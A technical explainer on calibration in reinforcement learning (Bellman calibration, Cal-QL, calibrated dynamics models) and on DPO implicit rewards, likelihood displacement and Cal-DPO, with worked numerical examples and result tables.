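An analyst can correct a value estimate after training with histogram binning, which replaces each value with the average Bellman target in its bin. One pass isn't enough, because the correction also changes the values of the next states, and therefore the targets. Van der Laan and Kallus's method repeatedly recalculates the targets from the corrected values and averages the new targets within bins of the original estimate. If both looping states start at 8, the first pass raises them to 8.2 and the second to 8.38. Each pass removes a tenth of the remaining gap to 10, so it takes 22 passes to get within 0.2.

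Isotonic regression chooses the number of bins automatically, but it may group the states differently on each pass, and then the guarantee about value error no longer holds. The recommended version runs isotonic regression once to choose the bins and then keeps them fixed. Its guarantees hold even if the original model can't represent the true values, but they require data on the actions that the new policy would take.

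In simulations, van der Laan and Kallus distorted the value estimates in known ways and then corrected them. The table gives the errors after correction as a fraction of the errors before it, over 100 runs.

| Problem with the estimate | Correction | Squared value error | Bellman calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scale and offset | Linear | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Training stopped too early | Isotonic | 0.78 | 0.74 |
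| Rewards changed after training | Linear | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Curved distortion | Linear | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Curved distortion | Isotonic | 0.92 | 0.54 |

When the rewards had changed, 100 recent examples were enough to correct a model trained on 2,000 old ones. In the last row, the calibration error fell by almost half but the squared value error fell by only 8%, so most of the value error must have come from something that relabelling can't fix.

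A test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, had a similar result. Van der Laan and Kallus corrected Q-values in this test because the recorded data overlapped too little with some of the eleven target policies to give reliable ratios. The recommended method cut Bellman calibration error by 21% but improved predictions of each policy's overall return by only about 2%. A linear correction and plain isotonic regression didn't help and could make calibration worse. Every correction helped when the original network had only a tenth as much training.

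### Why cautious values cause unlearning

The best-known use of "calibrated" for values concerns agents that first learn offline from a fixed dataset, then practise online and learn from the results.

Offline training tends to overestimate actions that are missing from the data. The agent looks for the action with the highest estimated value, which favours errors in the upward direction, and it can't try the action to find out. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, counters this with a penalty added to the usual squared error between Q-values and Bellman targets:

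α × (E[Q(s, a) for actions from the policy] − E[Q(s, a) for actions in the data]).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that earlier methods only took the lower of two estimates, while CQL directly penalizes high values for actions with little support in the data. Minimizing this penalty lowers the values of actions the policy would choose and raises the values of actions in the data.

The penalty often makes values far too low. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) showed how this can make a good policy worse once practice begins. Suppose the offline policy's usual action in some state has a true value of 0.6, but CQL estimates it at 0.2. While practising, the robot tries another action with a true value of 0.4 and learns that value from the results. The worse action now looks twice as good as the usual one, so the policy switches to it. The paper calls this unlearning.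 In a simulated pick-and-place task, CQL's success rate dropped when practice began, then recovered as the Q-values rose to their true range.

### Cal-QL's lower bound

Nakamoto and colleagues call a Q-function calibrated with respect to a reference policy μ if, for every state s in the dataset,

E[Q(s, a) for actions from the policy] ≥ V^μ(s).

If the reference policy in the example has a value of 0.5, the usual action's estimate must be at least 0.5 rather than 0.2, so it still looks better than the new action at 0.4.

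The method, Cal-QL, replaces Q(s, a) in the first half of the penalty with the larger of Q(s, a) and V^μ(s). Once a Q-value falls below V^μ(s), the penalty stops pushing it down. The change takes one line of code and adds no settings to tune. With a neural network, Cal-QL doesn't guarantee that the condition holds in every state.

The reference policy is normally the one that collected the data, because its value can be estimated from the recorded returns without bootstrapping. *Rainbow-DemoRL* (2026) points out that the reference value for a state may come from a single recorded return, which could be unusually high or low by chance. This may matter little in practice, since performance hardly changed when Nakamoto and colleagues replaced the recorded returns with a neural network's smoothed estimates in a kitchen task.

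They also explain why a lower bound helps by splitting the agent's regret, which is how far its policy's value V^π falls short of the best possible value V*:

V* − V^π = (V* − highest Q-value) + (highest Q-value − V^π).

The first part is large when the learned values are too low. The lower bound limits this part, as long as the reference policy is nearly as good as the best policy. The second part is large when the learned values are too high, and conservative training limits it.

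The table shows averages over 11 simulated tasks, including mazes, a kitchen and a robotic hand. IQL is another offline method. SAC is a standard online method, which here had access to the offline data but was not trained offline. Scores are out of 100. Regret runs from 0 to 1, and lower regret is better.

| Method | Score before practice | Score after practice | Regret during practice |
|---|---|---|---|
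| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| SAC with offline data | – | 23 | 0.86 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Cal-QL had the best final score on nine of the 11 tasks. The contrast with CQL was greatest on the pen-turning task with the robotic hand, where practice lowered CQL's score from 55 to 13 and raised Cal-QL's from 79 to 99.

The lower bound doesn't always matter. With a varied maze dataset, CQL's values were already above the reference values almost everywhere, so Cal-QL behaved just like CQL. In a narrower dataset, a scripted controller always took the ant-like robot from the same start to the same goal. CQL's values were much too low with this dataset, and it never recovered from the drop at the start of practice, while Cal-QL didn't drop at all.

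### Does the lower bound prevent unlearning?

Later studies found that it often doesn't. In the original experiments, the agent continued to train on the old dataset during practice. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) removed that data in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*. In a kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and IQL fell to almost zero and never recovered. Cal-QL's success rate fell and recovered, but struggled to rise above its starting level.

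Zhou and colleagues describe a "downward spiral". Conservative training makes the values of unfamiliar actions very low, and the Bellman targets for the first new experiences depend on the values of unfamiliar next actions. Those targets lower the values of the states the robot is visiting, which in turn lowers later targets. Cal-QL's condition covers only states in the old dataset, so it offers limited protection here.

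The proposed remedy, WSRL, lets the offline policy collect 5,000 steps of experience before training resumes, then switches to a standard online method with no conservative penalty. A real robot arm trained offline with Cal-QL inserted a peg in 13 of 20 trials. After 11 minutes of collecting experience and 7 minutes of training, it succeeded in all 20.

But keeping the old data isn't always the better choice. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, compared the options in 63 combinations of task, dataset and offline method. They predicted that an agent should stay close to the offline policy if that policy earns higher returns than the dataset does on average, and should keep training on the data if the dataset's average is higher. The prediction was right in 45 cases and the opposite of the actual result in three. When they used learned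 Q-values, some of them from Cal-QL, instead of actual returns, accuracy fell from 71% to 51% and the share of opposite results rose from 5% to 30%.

de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, argue that the scale of the values is only part of the problem. Cal-QL's performance dropped in three of four tasks when practice used SAC. An agent with continuous actions, such as joint movements, improves its policy by following the slope of the Q-function, and the right overall level doesn't guarantee the right slopes. SMAC trains the slopes to point towards actions that are common in successful parts of the data. It had no initial drop in any of six tasks, and its average regret with SAC was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.45 for Cal-QL or CQL. Some of this gain comes from a different optimizer, although giving the same optimizer to the other methods didn't make them equally stable.

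Small datasets are another difficulty. In *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 19 successful demonstrations of a kitchen task, then let them practise without the demonstrations. Cal-QL scored 0.23, CQL 0.06 and WSRL 0.64. A policy that simply copied the demonstrations scored 0.69 with no practice.

Some newer work builds on these ideas. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) uses Bellman targets computed over several steps. This brings conservative values closer to those of the policy that collected the data, and the agent avoids the usual drop in performance when online training begins. *FORCE* (2026) uses Cal-QL for the offline stage of training robot policies that follow written instructions.

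### Calibrated predictions of the next state

Some agents learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and use it to plan. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that these predictions should be calibrated. For a continuous quantity such as a robot's position, the test is the probability integral transform, as it is for density models. If the model passes, its 90% intervals contain the next position 90% of the time, a property called interval coverage.

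The correction uses held-out experience to count, for each stated probability p, how often the outcome fell below the model's p-th quantile. It then fits an increasing curve from the stated probabilities to the observed frequencies. In the earlier example of overly narrow temperature forecasts, 26% of temperatures fell below the 10th percentile, so the curve would map 0.10 to 0.26. Correcting every percentile this way would widen the 80% interval from 17.4–22.6 °C to the correct 14.9–25.1 °C.

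After each round of acting, the agent adds the new experience to its data, retrains the model on one part of the data, refits the correction on another part and plans with the corrected model. It has to refit the correction because a better plan takes it to different states, and a model calibrated for the old states may not be calibrated for the new ones.

Malik and colleagues prove that a calibrated model gives the correct value for a policy, but only on average over the states that the policy visits. For the two looping states, a model that always predicts a 50% chance of each state next, regardless of the current state, is calibrated because each state comes next half the time. Planning with this model gives values of 9.5 and 10.5. Their average of 10 is correct, but the true values are 5 and 15.

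The practical gains were nevertheless substantial in some tests. In one, an agent ordered perishable goods using sales data for the 100 best-selling items of a supermarket chain in Ecuador. It had to minimize the sum of wasted units and unmet demand.

| | Uncalibrated model | Recalibrated model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units wasted | 3,148 | 7,466 | 13,699 |
| Unmet demand | 17,358 | 9,327 | 11,817 |
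| Total | 20,506 | 16,793 | 25,516 |

The simple rule always stocked 1.5 times the expected demand. With the uncalibrated model, the agent ordered too little and often ran out. Recalibration increased waste but reduced the total by 18%, although the paper's text gives the improvement as 14%.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the recalibrated agent came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the leading method needed. On two other control tasks, it did at least as well as the uncalibrated agent. Malik and colleagues also tested an algorithm that repeatedly picks from several options, favouring those whose reward could plausibly be high. Recalibration nearly tripled its total reward on census data, from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200. Recalibration made no real difference on artificial data that fitted the algorithm's assumptions, where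 the predictions should already have been calibrated.

Coverage is a limited safety guarantee because an average of 90% could mean 100% in easy states and 80% in difficult ones. The method also corrects each dimension of the state separately, so if a state has ten independent dimensions, each with a correct 90% interval, the next state falls within all ten intervals only 35% of the time. Malik and colleagues add that an uncalibrated model can still plan well if it ranks the available actions correctly.

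### Equality, lower bound and coverage

The same value estimate can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a reference policy earns 0.4 and 1.2 per step in the two looping states, so that its values are 4 and 12. Valuing both states at 10 is Bellman calibrated but fails Cal-QL's condition, since 10 is less than 12. Values of 4.5 and 13 pass Cal-QL's condition and are below the true values of 5 and 15, which is the aim of conservative training. They aren't Bellman calibrated, because their Bellman targets are 4.55 and 13.2.

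| | Bellman calibration | Cal-QL | Calibrated dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scored | The value of a state | The value of the policy's actions in a state | The possible next states |
| What it must match | The average Bellman target | A reference policy's value | How often each outcome occurs |
| Kind of match | Equality on average | Lower bound in every state of the dataset | Correct interval coverage on average |
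| When it is imposed | After training | During offline training | After each round of model training |
| Error it allows | Very different states can share a value | Values can be far above the bound | Intervals can be too narrow in some states |

Cal-QL's condition is the only one of the three that applies to each state separately, but it isn't calibration in the usual sense because it doesn't require equality. Values that satisfy it would still do so if 100 were added to each. With γ = 0.9, the same change would move each value 10 above its Bellman target, so the estimate would no longer be Bellman calibrated. The conservative penalty and the squared error from the Bellman targets, which are also in Cal-QL's loss, prevent such high values.

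### Reading values from a policy's probabilities

Dodeja and colleagues obtain Q-values in a different way, from a policy that has only learned to copy demonstrations. They assume that the demonstrator chose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), so better actions were more likely. It follows that

Q(s, a) = V(s) + α × (ln π(a | s) + H(s)),

where H(s) is the entropy of the policy in that state, the average of −ln π(a | s).

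Suppose a policy chooses one action with a probability of 0.8 and another with 0.2, and α is 1. The entropy is 0.50, so the first action's Q-value is 0.28 above V(s) and the second's is 1.11 below it. If V(s) is 10, the Q-values are 10.28 and 8.89. If V(s) is 5, they are 5.28 and 3.89, but the probabilities are the same. Given α, the probabilities determine the difference between the Q-values but not the Q-values themselves.

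The method therefore measures V(s) by running the copied policy 50 to 100 times in simulation and recording the returns, and it assumes that α is 1. The level matters because the robot later compares the copied policy's action with one from a new policy, using a separate Q-function for each, and takes the action with the higher value. If the copied policy's values were all 5 too low, the robot might reject that policy's actions even when they were better. With measured levels, the robot scored 0.91 on the kitchen task, up from the copied policy's 0.69.

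## What is an implicit reward, and why do comparisons leave its level open?

The probabilities of a copied robot policy determine the differences between its Q-values but not their level. Similarly, the probabilities of a language model trained on human preferences imply a reward for every response. Comparisons between two responses show how far apart their rewards should be, but not how high either one is.

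### From comparisons to rewards

People usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give each a number. A preference dataset therefore contains prompts, each with two responses and a label showing which one a person (or another AI model) preferred. Researchers call the preferred response "chosen" and the other "rejected".

The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, connects such choices to rewards. If two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

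σ(r₁ − r₂) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

Rewards of 2.2 and 0, for example, give a probability of 0.90 that the first response is preferred. Fitting a reward model to the labels with log loss means minimizing −ln σ(r_w − r_l) for each pair, where w is the chosen response and l the rejected one. This is the RankNet loss with rewards as scores, so adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change it.

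In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model this way and then train the language model to maximize

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference policy, the model as it was before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It penalizes the policy for moving away from π_ref, since the policy might then produce responses that the reward model scores incorrectly. A larger β strengthens the penalty.

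### The optimal policy

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The partition function Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z(x) for r turns the objective into β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at 0, when π equals π*, so π* is optimal.

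Taking logarithms of the solution gives

ln(π*/π_ref) = r/β − ln Z(x).

The left side, usually multiplied by β, is the implicit reward. Anyone with access to both models' probabilities can calculate it for any response.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 and rewards of 2.30, 0 and 1.10. With β = 1, exp(r/β) is 10, 1 and 3, so Z(x) = 2 + 0.2 + 1.8 = 4. The optimal probabilities are 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45. The implicit rewards are 0.92, −1.39 and −0.29, each lower than the true reward by ln 4, or 1.39.

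Z(x) varies from prompt to prompt, so the same implicit reward can correspond to different true rewards across prompts. Even the optimal policy's implicit rewards are not scale calibrated in general, because no single function converts them into true rewards for every prompt.

### Direct preference optimization

Nobody can calculate Z(x) exactly for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that training doesn't require it. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both contain the same β ln Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

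−ln σ(β ln[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]).

Minimizing this loss trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or generating responses during training. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning method.

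### Two policies with the same loss

The cancellation also removes information about the level. Suppose the only comparison in the data for the three-response prompt is between the first two responses. The table shows two policies, again with β = 1.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Policy A, probability | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Policy A, implicit reward | 0.92 | −1.39 | −0.29 |
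| Policy B, probability | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Policy B, implicit reward | −0.69 | −3.00 | 0.39 |

Both policies make the chosen response ten times as likely as the rejected one, so both have a DPO loss of 0.095. But policy A raises the chosen response's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, while policy B lowers it to 0.1 and moves the lost probability to the unseen response.

Policy A is optimal for the rewards above, and Policy B is optimal for rewards of 2.30, 0 and 3.39. The two sets of rewards differ only in the value of the unseen response, which no comparison measures.

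Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the problem as one equation with two unknown probabilities. The two can rise together only until they add up to 1, but they can fall toward zero. In the example, the chosen response's probability could be as high as 0.91 or as low as one in a billion.

The equation assumes that some finite gap between the two responses minimizes the loss. But with a single label per pair, a wider gap always lowers the DPO loss. A corollary in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, the loss approaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses' probabilities go to 0 and the chosen ones' stay above 0, even if the chosen ones' are as low as one in a million.

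### Why a policy can't drift like a ranker

RankNet and DPO both depend only on differences, but a ranker can give its items any scores, while a policy's probabilities must add up to 1. For every prompt,

Σ π_ref(y | x) × [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] = 1,

where the sum runs over all responses. The average of π/π_ref, weighted by the reference probabilities, is always 1. For policy B, it is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 1.48 = 1.

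A constant therefore can't be added to the implicit reward of every response. With β = 1, adding 1 to all of them would multiply every probability by 2.72, so the probabilities would sum to 2.72 instead of 1. Rafailov and colleagues point out that many reward functions differ only by a constant for each prompt, and that the log-ratio form picks out the one whose partition function is 1.

This rules out the kind of drift that Yan and colleagues found in rankers, where all the scores in a list can move together. In a policy, the level can drift only for the responses in the data, and the rewards of other responses must move in the opposite direction.

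Normalization fixes the level over all responses together, but when responses are long, it barely restricts the level of the few labelled ones. A response with a log-probability of −247 could become a thousand times more likely, and the total probability of all other responses would change by less than 10⁻¹⁰⁴.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace this freedom to how DPO uses its data. They split the loss into a part that favours preferred responses and a regularizer that keeps the policy near the reference. The regularizer needs no preference labels, so it could cover every possible response, but standard DPO estimates it only from the labelled pairs. With the full regularizer, any optimal policy would have the same ratio π/π_ref for all unseen responses, a higher ratio for preferred responses and a lower one for dispreferred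 ones. Policy A meets this condition, with ratios of 2.5 for the chosen response, 0.75 for the unseen one and 0.25 for the rejected one. Policy B doesn't, because its ratio for the chosen response (0.5) is lower than its ratio for the unseen one (1.48).

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, reach a similar diagnosis. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different optimization problem, in which the penalty for leaving the reference policy covers only responses in the data. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward as the labelled ones, the optimal policy for this second problem cuts the probability of every labelled response to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference value. The factor is 1/e because a response whose probability is t times its reference value contributes t ln t to the penalty,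 which is lowest at t = 1/e. This result describes optimal policies and doesn't show how the probabilities change during training.

### Chosen responses do lose probability

DPO often lowers the probability of both responses. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives average log-probabilities for GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, trained on 100 pairs of dialogue responses.

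| Passes through the data | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Training widened the gap elevenfold, as intended, but the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 61 nats on average. A thousand passes is far more than developers normally use, but chosen responses also lose probability in ordinary training. In *Cal-DPO*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and found that the implicit rewards of chosen responses fell below zero. To prevent this, they proposed tying the rewards to fixed values. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell in Pythia-410M.

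Once a chosen response starts to lose probability, it also tends to keep losing it. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes through a set of Reddit summaries. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), DPO's implicit rewards were high in the first steps of training and low after that, on every dataset.

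### Why the level falls instead of rising

The loss allows the chosen response's probability to rise or fall, so it doesn't by itself explain why the probability so often falls. Researchers have proposed several causes, which can act together.

The choice of reference policy is one influence on the level of implicit rewards. Responses drawn from the reference policy have an average implicit reward of −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. In the example, it is −0.27 for policy A and −0.50 for policy B. Developers often prepare the reference policy by supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, so those responses become typical of its output. *From r to Q* (2024) argues that their average implicit reward should then fall too. In its experiments on Reddit summaries, the chosen responses' implicit rewards fell when the reference policy had been fine-tuned this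 way and stayed above zero when it had not.

This can't be the whole explanation, because *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports similar falls in base models that had no supervised fine-tuning. The paper uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen responses' average log-probability during successful training.

A second cause is that the two responses share the model's weights. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, the directions in which changing the weights raises each one fastest. DPO gives both the same weight, so a small training step on one pair moves the weights along g_w − g_l. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show that the chosen log-probability then changes in proportion to

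|g_w|² − g_w · g_l,

and the rejected one in proportion to g_w · g_l − |g_l|². Suppose the gradients have lengths of 1 and 2 and their dot product is 1.6. The chosen log-probability changes by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 units and the rejected one by 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. Both fall, but the gap grows by 1.8, so the loss improves.

For a single pair, the chosen response can lose probability this way only if the two responses' gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients usually point in similar directions, since both responses answer the same prompt in fluent text.

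Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score with almost the same form, using the model's internal vectors instead of gradients. It is the dot product of the two responses' summed vectors minus the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with different scores in each group. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this loss. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one.

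The third cause, called the squeezing effect, comes from softmax. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of a rejected token raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains most. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.7, the chosen token 0.1 and the rejected token 0.2. One gradient step of size 1 against the rejected token changes these to 0.88, 0.07 and 0.06, so the chosen token also loses probability, even though the step was only meant to lower the rejected token.

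DPO also pushes the chosen response up, and with three separate logits this would outweigh the squeeze. But in longer responses, the two pushes act on predictions that follow different words, so they need not balance. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) tracked several kinds of response during DPO and found that all of them, including the chosen ones, eventually lost probability, while outputs that were already likely gained it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a training method designed to counteract the squeeze. The method stopped the model's most confident response from gaining probability and raised the probability of the chosen responses.

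### When the fall does harm

A fall in the chosen response's probability is harmful only if worse responses gain probability. Policy B is better than policy A if the unseen response's true reward is 3.39, and worse if it is 1.10.

Razin and colleagues call the fall in the chosen response's probability "benign" if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and "catastrophic" if they are much worse. They saw both when they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" gained. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so subtracting one word's vector from the other's cancels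 much of what they share. Training along the remaining direction can raise the probability of unrelated or opposite words.

The same problem caused safety training to reduce refusals. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach two models to refuse harmful requests, with pairs of responses the models had written themselves. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop.

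The fall matters less in general instruction following, because many different responses are acceptable. DPO has often improved models at such tasks, which suggests that the fall is frequently harmless there. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that earlier studies found losses mainly in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct.

How far the probabilities fall may also matter. After one pass through the Reddit summaries, Pipano and colleagues' DPO model had already lowered the probability of many chosen summaries, but 51.8% of the time GPT-4 still preferred its output to the original model's. This share dropped to 45.0% after two passes and 34.7% after four. A modified loss that limited the fall kept the share at about 51% throughout. Longer training can do other damage, so the comparison doesn't prove that the falling probabilities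 caused the decline.

The chosen response's implicit reward can still be a useful warning sign. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for agents that carry out customer-service tasks with software tools. A positive chosen reward was a better guide to the best version of the model than the size of the gap between chosen and rejected rewards. The gap can be large even when the model has become less likely to take actions it previously got right.

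But *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that raising the probability of better responses did not consistently improve performance. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained the model Qwen3.5-4B on pairs about financial filings, using a version of DPO with an extra term that rewards high probability for the chosen response. The chosen responses' implicit reward stayed almost flat, and over 96% of the growth in the gap between chosen and rejected responses came from a fall in the rejected responses' implicit reward.

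| Task | Preference pairs for this task? | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting three facts from a filing | No | −0.55 |
| Writing a tool call in a fixed format | Yes | −3.5 |
| Assigning a query to one of five categories | No | −30 |

The average reward of the chosen responses didn't reflect the 30-point loss, because the training pairs included no examples of that task. Yuan suggests that the task's score fell most because its one-label answers least resembled the long responses that dominated the preference data. The experiment covered only three tasks and had no comparison run without the extra term, so it can't establish the cause.

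## How does Cal-DPO calibrate an implicit reward, and does it work?

Xiao and colleagues proposed Cal-DPO in 2024, after seeing chosen responses lose probability under DPO. The method adds two squared errors to the DPO loss, so the loss depends on the levels of the implicit rewards as well as the difference between them. Each error compares one response's log-ratio with a fixed target, positive for the chosen response and negative for the rejected one.

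### The definition

The paper calls an implicit reward scale calibrated if

ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y)/β

for every prompt x and response y in the dataset, where r is the true reward. The left side is the implicit reward without the factor β.

Like scale calibration in ranking, this condition applies to each response separately. But it is stricter than Yan and colleagues' version, which accepts any single function that turns scores into targets. If β times every log-ratio were exactly 3 below the true reward, adding 3 would recover the true rewards, so the scores would satisfy Yan and colleagues' condition but not this one.

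Xiao and colleagues distinguish their definition of calibration from confidence calibration, in which a language model's confidence should match how often its answers are right. Their target is a reward instead of a frequency, so a model could have perfectly calibrated implicit rewards and still be overconfident about facts, or the reverse. The paper also cites earlier work on calibration in classification, ranking, unsupervised learning and reinforcement learning, but its reference for unsupervised learning is the 2017 study by Guo and colleagues, which is about classifiers.

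### The loss

If the true rewards are known, the squared error between each log-ratio and r/β can go straight into the loss. Preference data usually show only which response won, so Cal-DPO gives every chosen response a reward of 1/2 and every rejected response a reward of −1/2. Writing s_w and s_l for the two log-ratios, the full loss is

−ln σ(s_w − s_l) + (s_w − 1/(2β))² + (s_l + 1/(2β))².

The first term is the DPO loss with its β set to 1. The other two pull the log-ratios towards 1/(2β) and −1/(2β).

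Policies A and B from the previous section have the same DPO loss, 0.095, although A raises the chosen response's probability and B lowers it. With β = 1, Cal-DPO's targets for the chosen and rejected log-ratios are 0.5 and −0.5. A's log-ratios are 0.92 and −1.39, which give a Cal-DPO loss of 1.05. B's are −0.69 and −3.00, which give 7.75. Training on the Cal-DPO loss would therefore favour A.

This is the same idea as the combined loss for ranking models, with the squared errors as the pointwise part. Squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average label. If a response won 70% of its comparisons, its average label would be 0.2, and the log-ratio that minimizes the squared errors alone would be 0.2/β. But UltraFeedback, the dataset in the paper's main experiments, has one pair per prompt, so a response normally has a single label. A response that won narrowly then gets the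 same target as one that was far better. Finer targets were possible, because GPT-4 had scored every response in that dataset.

### What the two theorems claim

The paper's theorems concern an idealized version of the loss, which uses known rewards and covers every possible response. Apart from a constant, it is

KL(π* ‖ π) + E_ref[(ln(π/π_ref) − r/β)²],

where π* is the optimal policy for RLHF and E_ref is the average over responses from the reference policy. Estimating this from one chosen and one rejected response gives nearly the training loss when β is small. With rewards of 1/2 and −1/2 and β = 0.1, the estimate puts a weight of 0.99995 on the chosen response, while the training loss puts a weight of 1 on it.

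Theorem 1 concerns the first part. It states that minimizing this part is equivalent to weighted maximum likelihood, which trains on all responses and gives more weight to those with higher rewards. The theorem also gives a formula for the gradient, in which each response's log-probability has the weight

π*/π_ref − π/π_ref.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, each with a reference probability of 0.5, and their rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. With β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. At the start of training, the weights are 1.46 − 1 = 0.46 for the better response and 0.54 − 1 = −0.46 for the worse one, so training raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one. Xiao and colleagues call the downward push a "negative gradient" and argue that maximum likelihood lacks it.

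That contrast can't hold for the idealized loss. The proof shows that the two losses differ only by a constant, so their exact gradients are equal. Maximum likelihood has no term that explicitly lowers a response's probability, but raising one response's probability lowers the others because the probabilities must sum to 1. The gradients differ only when training estimates them from a few sampled responses, as it does in practice.

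RLHF minimizes the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), which is large when the policy often gives responses that the optimal policy rarely gives. Minimizing it concentrates probability on a few good responses, which researchers call mode-seeking. Minimizing the forward divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), instead spreads probability widely, because this divergence is large when the policy rarely gives responses that the optimal policy often gives. Theorem 2 states that the idealized Cal-DPO loss is an upper bound on the reverse divergence, so that Cal-DPO is also mode-seeking. Xiao and colleagues add that, with enough data and a large enough model, DPO, RLHF and Cal-DPO all reach the same optimal policy.

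### Do the methods share an optimum?

Neither claim holds in general, as two small examples show. The calculations are not in the paper.

The upper bound fails in the first example. Suppose two responses have reference probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 and both have a reward of 0, so the optimal policy is the reference policy. For a policy that gives each response a probability of 0.5, the reverse divergence is 1.61, but the supposed upper bound is 1.25. The error is in the last step of the proof, which replaces a quarter of the unweighted sum of squared errors with the average squared error under the reference policy. That step is valid if every response has a reference probability of at least 1/4, which is possible only with four or fewer responses.

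The second example concerns the shared optimum. The probabilities of all responses must add up to 1, so the log-ratios can equal r/β for every response only if

Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) = 1.

The left side is the partition function Z(x), so exact calibration over all responses requires Z(x) = 1. For the two responses with rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, Z is 1.128. The optimal policy's log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, which both fall below their targets by ln Z, or 0.12.

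| | Better response | Worse response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities that would meet both targets | 0.824 | 0.303 | 1.128 |
| RLHF's optimal policy | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1 |
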